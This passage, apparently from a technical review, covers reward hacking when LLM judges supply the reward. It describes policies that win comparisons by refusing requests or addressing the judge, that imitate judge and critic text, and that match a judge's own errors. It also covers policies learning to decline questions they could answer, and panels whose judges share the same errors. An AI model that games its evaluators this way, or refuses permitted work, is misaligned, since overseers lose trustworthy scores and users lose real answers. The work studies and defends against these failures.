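| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy in the third row is the one that refused requests. The policy in the second row came from a further experiment with a reasoning judge, in which each answer's reward was its win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. That policy also learned to address the judge. Without style control, it won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on the other set of prompts.

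This is the strongest published counterexample to the quality check. The Arena-Hard test followed the usual advice to keep the evaluation judge out of training, take it from another developer and use held-out prompts. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B would surely lose most comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a policy that beats Gemini 90% of the time would probably have a win rate above 90% against its own starting model. Both the reward and the win rate would have looked excellent while users got refusals.

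The result has limits. The policy's scores rose sharply only after several hundred steps, so a shorter run might have ended before the problem appeared. Of the three starting models, only Llama-3.1-8B reached this level on Arena-Hard. The reward was entirely a judge's score, whereas a policy trained on factual precision alone gets no reward for persuading a judge. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a quality check whose judge is outside the reward. It also doesn't show how the judges of late 2026 would have fared, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

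Transfer to other judges also occurred in Zhou's mathematics runs. A Llama judge that was not used in training accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%.

A simple alarm for win rates that rise too fast or too far would have caught the Llama policy. It is implausible that an 8-billion-parameter model would suddenly match o3 at creative writing, and a person can see the problem by reading a few of its answers. Teams need such an alarm once a judge is part of the reward.

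### A held-out test with the same judge

The problem can arise by accident, as it did in a case from April 2026. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) compared four reward mixes on four models, in 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the policy's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions that Su kept out of training, jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

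GPT-4o was the judge for that test too. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, it marked 31.3% of the policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve, but even the lower figure is nearly five times the share of answers that contained the reference. Five repeat gradings of the same answers differed by about a percentage point, so the judge overrated them consistently.

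The policy had learned a heavily structured layout. To test whether layout alone could affect the judge's scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat the answers of several models without changing their content. Scores for the unaffected models rose by 7 to 13 points. The hacked policy's score fell by 4 points on HotpotQA but rose by 10 on SimpleQA, so the evidence is mixed on whether it had already gained all it could from the judge's bias. GPT-4o may also have added some correct answers while reformatting, which would make the layout effect look larger than it is.

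Keeping the test questions out of training did not help here, because the judge's weakness applied to any question. The judge failed even though it had access to the reference answer. Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because 15 of the original 16 runs did not have the problem either. At a failure rate of one in 16, the probability of seeing only clean runs by luck drops below 5% after 47 runs.

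### What determines when it starts

Two hypotheses about the timing would lead teams to choose different judges. One is that the gap in ability between policy and judge matters, so a judge strong enough for a small policy becomes unsafe for a larger one. The other is that the judge's own ability matters most, whatever the policy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested both with 12 combinations of policy and judge on school mathematics. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and the judges 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges never saw the correct answers. Wang measured the fooled share, meaning the share of wrong answers the judge newly accepts among those it would originally have rejected:

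fooled share = (f now − f at start) / (1 − f at start)

If a judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and accepts 47% later, the fooled share is 0.31 / 0.84, or 37%.

The two hypotheses predicted opposite results for one pair of combinations. The 3B judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over its 1.5B policy. If that gap determined how quickly a policy exploits its judge, the 0.5B policy should have been slower. It was 2.6 times faster, reaching a fooled share of 30% at about step 17, compared with step 45 for the 1.5B policy. A second pair gave the same result. Over all 12 combinations, the final fooled share was lower for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.69. The data were too few to separate the two hypotheses formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the case that worries people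 most, a weak judge with a much stronger policy, remains largely untested here.

The judge's model family mattered as much as its size. The table gives the final fooled share for the 0.5B policy.

| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 98% (1.5B) | 37% (7B) |
| Llama 3 | 83% (3B) | 67% (8B) |
| OLMo 2 | 99% (1B) | 85% (7B) |

None of the 12 combinations improved average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points. With the smallest OLMo judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. Training on correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy had room to improve, but the smaller policy showed no clear gain from the same training.

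### Which weakness the policy finds

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* asks which one a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so the paper multiplies the two rates:

exposure = answers per step × share showing the behaviour × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose a run generates 256 answers per step. If one kind of worthless answer makes up 4% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it is rewarded about 6 times per step. If a second worthless kind makes up only 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The first kind should come to dominate the policy's output, even though the judge is wrong about the second more often.

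The researchers measured both rates before training for 14 kinds of worthless answer. One of these kinds took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it was the kind with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's error rate alone were right in only 6 of those 12 runs. The researchers also designed six further runs in which exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different behaviours. Predictions recorded in advance were right about which behaviour would take over in all six, and roughly right about when.

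All of this happened on hard problems. When the judge accepts about 20% of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.9, compared with only 0.7 when it accepts 64%. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore gets the largest advantage on problems where honest attempts usually fail, which agrees with Zhou's ceiling.

The method has a serious limitation. The base policy produced these answers only 19 times in nearly 175,000 samples, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning first. Without planting, nothing took over within 300 steps. A team can also measure exposure only for behaviours it already knows about. Nobody would have thought to list the Llama policy's strategy beforehand, and it appeared late, as one would expect of a behaviour that was very rare at the start. A clean 300-step trial is therefore poor evidence of how a policy will behave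 at step 1,000.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern with planted biases. Its test environment, CHERRL, keeps a clean score from one judge and adds a bonus whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. This makes it possible to measure when hacking starts. In the six settings where Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus, hacking began between steps 68 and 478.

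When hacking began depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers show the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. Hacking began by step 116 in the three settings with ratios above 0.9, and at step 301 or later in the three with lower ratios. Ordinary training probably makes a feature that accompanies good work more common, and the bonus then reinforces it. Once hacking had started, it spread quickly except where the feature was a strict format that the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

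CHERRL also gives a small example of a quality check failing to detect the damage. After training with the self-praise bonus on instruction following, the policy's IFBench score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the learned style appealed to Arena-Hard's judge. The Arena-Hard score may also have had little room to fall, because the model was winning only about a tenth of its comparisons with a much stronger opponent.

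An alternative is an agent that reads answers from different stages of training and looks for habits that have spread. It has access to the reward but not the clean score. Its best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed hacking in three of the six. The test used only runs with a single planted bias, but a person would also have noticed the Llama policy's refusals by comparing early answers with late ones.

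### Stronger judges

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but every policy still ended with severe reward hacking. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers also tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but none prevented the hacking.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its policies were trained on medical and science questions, with a judge deciding which criteria on a list each answer met. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of these decisions, and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. When gpt-oss-120b supplied the reward, the reward and the panel's score rose closely together. Even so, the panel unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. That share showed no upward trend,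 which suggests a steady error rate more than a policy getting better at exploiting the judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, whose debate experiment is described next, report in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that every policy they trained alone against an LLM judge learned to hack it. They hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless training includes something to counter this.

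### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) propose adding debate, in which a second player points out the flaws in an answer before the judge decides. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

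In the ordinary set-up, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate set-up, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short objection. The judge read both, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. Neither set-up used the correct answers to compute rewards, so the researchers could use them to measure the results of training.

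| Reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | accuracy held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | – |

The critic closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. This gain is small, and the published statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several answers to one problem as independent. What happened after the peak matters more in practice, because a team using the judge alone would have to stop training at the right moment and couldn't tell when that was without correct answers.

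The difference arose because, without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all the solver's answers contained text made to look like it came from the judge or the critic, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same habits.

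A judge weakened by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words was easier to hack. Letting the solver answer the critic's objection brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the standard judge with a critic. With the standard judge, this extra round showed no benefit in preliminary tests.

In a side experiment directly relevant to rewarding a win rate, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once and rewarded the one it chose, hoping that a correct solution would expose an incorrect one. The policy hacked this reward faster than the single-solution reward, because the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. Direct comparison usually makes a judge better at telling two answers apart, as Landesberg's experiments showed, but the same sensitivity helps a policy learn the judge's mistaken preferences faster. The test was preliminary, but its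 result is consistent with the comparison-trained policy's success on Arena-Hard.

Debate has a similar weakness, since the critic also earns its reward by convincing the judge. Without a limit on the length of its objections, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic used capital letters and exaggerated claims. One version of its instructions required it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver.

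It is still uncertain whether the benefit is general. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues with a similar design, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge and the hacking got worse. They point out that that study used easier problems, most of which its policy could already solve, and limited how long the policy could reason. No one has shown that either difference explains the opposite result. Debate also takes longer to train, since half of each batch goes to the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

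Mathematics suits debate unusually well because a critic can point to a wrong step and a judge can check it. The judge has much less to verify when a critic objects that an essay is dull or a biography is padded. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. Liu and colleagues used a judge in that role, and it gave the refusals high scores.

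## Whether a second judge or a panel catches what the first one missed

Adding more judges can help catch a policy that fools one judge, but it helps less if the judges make mistakes on the same answers.

Suppose three judges each miss a flaw 30% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote misses it when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Suppose each judge misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, a majority vote of three judges misses about 22%, and a majority vote of nine misses 10%. If the judges all miss the same flaws, a majority vote misses 30% however many judges there are. Real panels fall in between. For example, if half of each judge's misses are flaws that no judge notices and the other half are independent, nine judges miss 16%, and adding more judges can't bring that below the 15% that no judge notices.

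Adding judges makes a win rate only modestly more accurate, even when their errors are independent. If the policy is truly better on 40% of prompts, a judge that is right 70% of the time gives it a 46% win rate. A majority vote of three such judges with independent errors is right 78% of the time and gives 44%, which is slightly closer to the true rate. If all three judges make the same errors, the win rate stays at 46%.

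A similar limit applies when a team averages scores instead of counting votes. If each of m judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

Adding judges shrinks the term containing m, but the variance can't fall below ρσ². A panel of m judges is equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ at 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.5.

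The formula leaves out any bias that is the same on every prompt. If all the judges favour confident answers, their win rates all shift in the same direction, and averaging them does not remove the shift.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

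Using models from different developers removed little of this agreement. Sharing a developer raised it by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of the best available models may be less diverse than it looks.

These shared mistakes affect judging because a judge tends to accept an error it would have made itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their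 own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Keeping a judge out of training therefore doesn't make its errors independent of the policy's.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The table shows how the correlation changed with the set-up. The last row comes from a different test, RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

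| Set-up | Average correlation | Independent judges the panel is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.394 | 2.17 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.399 | 2.15 |
| More random sampling | 0.393 | 2.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.456 | 1.94 |
| Choosing between two answers | 0.440 | 1.99 |

Changing the prompt did not affect how similar the judges' errors were, and step-by-step reasoning made them more similar. The errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the sentence pairs. Some of those errors are debatable, because people also disagree about many of these sentences. But the RewardBench pairs have clear right answers, and on those the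 best judge alone scored 95.5% while the panel scored 92.7%. A team would need labelled data to know which judge was best.

Newer judges show the same pattern on open-ended text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested small GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 models alongside Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. On all seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers that people had rated on scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On one set of assistant replies, agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

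The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Larger models from the same three developers repeated 95%. No jury of these judges did significantly better than its best member. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, which would overstate the models' errors. That explanation would not help a team much, since teams usually give every judge the same instructions.

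Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every member of a panel is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the study tested solving rather than judging. But the same limit applies to judges, because no voting rule can correct a comparison that every judge gets wrong.

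### What a panel can guarantee under optimisation

Optimisation makes shared errors matter more because it favours answers that benefit from them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple case in which a model writes K answers to a prompt and the one with the highest average score from a panel is chosen. They write each judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset that is the same for every answer to that prompt, and an error that varies with the answer. The offsets don't affect which answer wins.

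The analysis assumes that the judges' scores share a common scale, and that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v for the panel's average error. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is then at most

2 × √(2v × ln K)

Suppose each judge's error has variance 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With K = 32 answers to choose from, the limit is 5.3 for one judge and 4.2 for a panel of four. Even an unlimited panel lowers it only to 3.7. Increasing K to 1,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

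RL can break the assumption about the judges' errors. The guarantee covers a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay centred on zero, with the same limited spread, whatever the search has already tried. If a policy learns a phrase that all the judges overrate, their errors are no longer centred on zero. Afrin and Shihab state that their result does not cover a policy that keeps changing during training in ways that break this condition.

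The team can't determine v from the judges' scores either. If every judge overrates a stock phrase by one point, the scores are the same as if the phrase really made answers one point better, and the judges agree in both cases. Low disagreement is therefore no evidence that a panel is right. The team needs a measure of quality from outside the panel.

A stronger judge is an imperfect outside measure. When the team subtracts that judge's score from the panel's, any noise in the judge's score looks like an error the whole panel shares. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, but such pairs are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

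In one test, averaging five reward models instead of using one raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the scores overstated quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than a plain average. The model writing the answers was correct in only 3% of its attempts, so the gain may be a different size with stronger models.

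### Why a panel accepts the same wrong answers

In Zhou's school mathematics runs, which also show what happens to a panel, a policy learned to convince a judge without becoming more accurate. Zhou attributes this to the judge having no reference answer, so it can only assess whether a solution looks right. In self-play, where one model writes and judges the answers, training favours wrong answers that look right. The policy learned more than a formatting trick. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

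Zhou then showed the answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers. After training, it accepted 55% in the mildest of three runs and 65% on average. In the mildest run, the panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and in 117 of those cases none of the three judges had accepted the policy's earlier answer. So self-play against one judge produced wrong answers that the other judges also accepted.

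Other defences did little better. A larger Qwen judge, with 14 billion parameters, still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. The original judge still accepted 71.9% when told to recompute the solution and reject anything uncertain. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

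Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's worked far better. The judge still saw the policy's answer, but accepted it only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in this test of 128 questions. On the full set of 1,319 questions, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer had nearly the same rate.

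To see why this works, let s be the share of questions that the judge solves correctly, among those the policy gets wrong. A judge that reaches its own answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge makes any mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

Here the judge solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 0.07. The recomputing judge's rate was ten times that, so its supposedly fresh calculation must have followed the answer it was shown.

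When used as the reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer also accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs, but the policy's accuracy did not improve. Zhou got similar protection with a Gemma policy. In those runs, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the solving judge had 2,048 with reasoning switched on, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra tokens for reasoning.

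### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The limit on false positives is useful only if the judge can do the task. Zhou found this in a coding test that selected the judge's favourite among 16 programs. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution first, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which usually got its own solution wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

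In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) replied in September with a test of stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs, and the search kept the two highest-scoring programs from each batch as the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests available to the search and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests checked whether the programs worked. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

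| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge quoted the faulty line, described what it did and gave the program full marks for it. Having the judge commit to its own solution first removed the problem. On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input, and programs came to score well by matching it. In one run, the final programs scored 0.99 but passed only 0.667 of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution.

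This result agrees with Zhou's limit but shows that a judge's average accuracy can hide exploitable errors. If a judge solves 93% of tasks, a policy can still earn full reward on the other 7% by reproducing the judge's mistakes. Because training optimizes for reward, it pushes the policy toward those mistakes.

Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve each task beforehand and checking its solutions with the hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus, which solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. If that rate is typical, the chance of committing to a correct solution in both runs was about one in nine, so the perfect result in the table may be partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task in all three attempts, and even as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 faulty programs. A team should therefore have the judge solve each task several times, and should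 not assume that the more expensive model is the safer judge.

The study covers four small tasks, two of which showed no gap under any judge. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also checked the default judges in eight popular software frameworks. None of the 24 relevant set-ups required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine included an instruction to work out the solution with the candidate answer already in view, which is the version that failed in Zhou's experiment.

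### From one right answer to open-ended quality

Zhou's remedy depends on matching two answers, but two good histories of the Suez Canal will not match. The judge could still write its own history first and use it as a reference, but a reference can mislead when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, and showing the judge only the reference was no better than showing it nothing extra. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped.

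Having the judge write its own answer gives weaker protection if the response it is judging doesn't have to match that answer. Arena-Hard's instructions include this step, but the Llama policy described earlier still won most of its Arena-Hard comparisons with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Having a judge commit to evidence instead of an answer can also make its verdicts less reliable. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence from two answers and then choose between them using only those notes. Agreement with human preferences fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, and swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict more often. The notes had probably lost details that mattered for the choice. Asking for evidence did little harm when the judges could still see the full answers.

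Zhou's diagnosis applies to judges of essays better than the remedy does. These judges also respond to how good an answer looks, and the policies that won by refusing requests exploited this. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating one answer at a time give scores near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation. Showing the judge two answers at once can help, but the debate experiments showed that a policy can exploit that set-up too.

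Gozel's objection is harder to answer in open-ended work. A judge with a poor idea of what makes a good biography will reward biographies that share its faults. A team has no hidden tests to check the judge's own attempt, so people would have to assess it.

### What independence requires in practice

A judge from another developer is the easiest addition, but the measured correlations suggest it adds little. A team can check this before paying for a panel by having people label about 200 pairs of answers from the policy and the starting model. Kohli's estimates of the correlation settled at roughly that number of items. The most useful figure is how many of the policy's real losses both judges miss. The team should choose a second judge that catches what the first misses, even if its overall accuracy is slightly lower. Someone should read the answers when the two judges disagree, but agreement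 is only weak evidence that they are right.

Giving a judge different evidence can help much more than changing the model. When Kumar and colleagues asked three judges whether claims had support in a document, accuracy was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The most expensive judge without the document did far worse than the cheapest one with it. In another test, a judge shown only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. However, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints from 12 to 21 per error-free answer. A second judge that reads the same search results used for the training reward will repeat any errors in them, so it needs a separate search.

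A different kind of test is the most independent check on a judge, because its errors have different causes. Random inputs exposed the interval bug in code that the judge had praised. For histories of the Suez Canal, a team could write ten questions that a good answer should settle, such as who paid for the canal and why Egypt nationalised it, and count how many the policy's answer covers. The one-sentence reply would fail this test even if a judge liked its tone, and so would a long answer full of accurate facts about other canals. The questions have to stay out of the reward, or the policy will learn to answer only those ten.

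## Losses that an average win rate does not show

Even if the judge returns the right verdict on every prompt, a win rate can hide serious damage, because it averages over prompts of very different kinds. If category k makes up a share sₖ of the prompts, and the policy's win rate there is wₖ, then

win rate = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

Suppose the policy loses every comparison on 5% of the prompts, perhaps all those that ask for a table, and wins 53% of the rest. Its win rate is 0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × 53% = 50.35%, so it passes the quality check. It might pass even if it had not improved on the other prompts. It would then win 50% of those, for an overall win rate of 47.5%, and on 805 prompts only a result below 47.1% counts as evidence of a loss.

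Real model updates mix gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on IFBench rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts and better on 11.3%. On hard olympiad mathematics, the average rose by 7.3 points, but results got worse on 6% of the problems. These scores compare successive products, so they don't show how much a single round of RL would change results, but gains can offset losses in its average too.

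### Results by category

Reporting the win rate for each kind of prompt can reveal these losses. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) shows what separate tests can find. After an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its scores on general knowledge and instruction following barely moved (+0.4% and +0.7%), but its score for robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. The training used example answers and DPO, not RL, so the result doesn't show how often RL does this kind of damage.

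Detecting a loss in one category requires enough prompts in that category. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compares a model's win rate in one category with its win rate in all the others, using a two-proportion z-test. Suppose a policy wins 30% of 40 prompts about tables and 51% of the other 765. The difference is 21 points with a standard error of about 8, so z is −2.6. This would be significant at the 5% level if tables were the only category tested, but not after a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories. A 40% win rate on those 40 prompts would not be significant even without the correction. A team that cares about small categories should therefore add prompts to them and weight each category by its natural proportion when calculating the overall win rate.

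Listing the individual prompts the policy lost is an unreliable way to find losses that the average win rate does not show. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which comparing one answer per question before and after an update missed 42% of the questions that had really changed and flagged 25% of those that had not.

### Better style, less substance

Gains can also hide losses within a single verdict. Suppose the policy's histories of the Suez Canal now leave out who paid for it but are better organised. If the omission lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.4 and the better organisation raises them by 0.5, the net change is +0.1, so the policy wins 52.5% of its comparisons. Judged on content alone, it would win 40%. Reporting win rates by category does not reveal this loss, because both changes occur on every prompt.

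This can happen even with an unbiased judge. Some readers would accept the trade, but the team can't decide whether to accept it from the 52.5% alone. In practice, judges also confuse the two qualities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which LLM judges often mistook fluency for relevance and weighted criteria unevenly.

Asking the judge about each criterion in a separate call can show when a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. Rao and Callison-Burch made this their main method, citing work that recommends it to counter halo effects, in which a good impression on one quality raises the ratings for the others. They did not test the recommendation, and a judge that rates fluent answers as more relevant may still do so when asked only about relevance. The earlier test, which counts how many predetermined questions an answer settles, is safer because good organisation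 does not raise the count.

### Twelve answers about former states

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is the most thorough study of a hidden loss. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so guessing raised the average reward only when the policy was right more than half the time.

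Most of the graders were LLM judges that estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. When a judge accepted everything it rated above 0.5, it accepted many wrong answers, and policies learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the acceptance thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For one Qwen judge, this meant a threshold of about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had rated 0.96.

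Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and this judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained policy on new questions about 187 former states whose capitals it could name before training. It answered "I don't know" to 98% of them, including those about the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but still answered nearly all the questions about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had declined, so training had not erased this knowledge.

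To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge and edited only those twelve. The table shows what share of the known former-state capitals each policy then declined to give.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

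Four rejected answers among 750 questions were enough to make Llama decline most questions in the category. The policies also distinguished more sharply between kinds of question than their judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama policies trained with that judge declined 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

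The overall number of refusals did not reveal this loss. At the strict setting, policies trained with the judges declined 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions. Policies that said "I don't know" equally often, but whose grader rejected correct answers at random, declined 26.6. A panel did not help, because the judges rejected many of the same answers. A majority of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and policies trained with the panel declined 85% of the category for Qwen and 95% for Llama.

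### What a win rate would have shown

Yue and Vance did not measure a win rate, but their results allow a good estimate. They scored each policy on new questions by giving 100 for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Imagine an evaluation judge that knows the answers and prefers them in that order. If training changes only which questions the policy answers, each right answer it gives up turns a tie into a loss, and each wrong answer it drops turns a tie into a win. Those changes are worth half a point each, just as they are in the score, so

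win rate = 50% + change in score

With the strict Qwen judge, Llama's score on a set of questions about well-known subjects fell from 80.7 to 69.0. The win rate would have been about 38%, low enough to show clearly that something was wrong. But because the policy was declining 61% of all questions, the low win rate would have suggested too many refusals in general, and the natural response to that is to loosen the judge.

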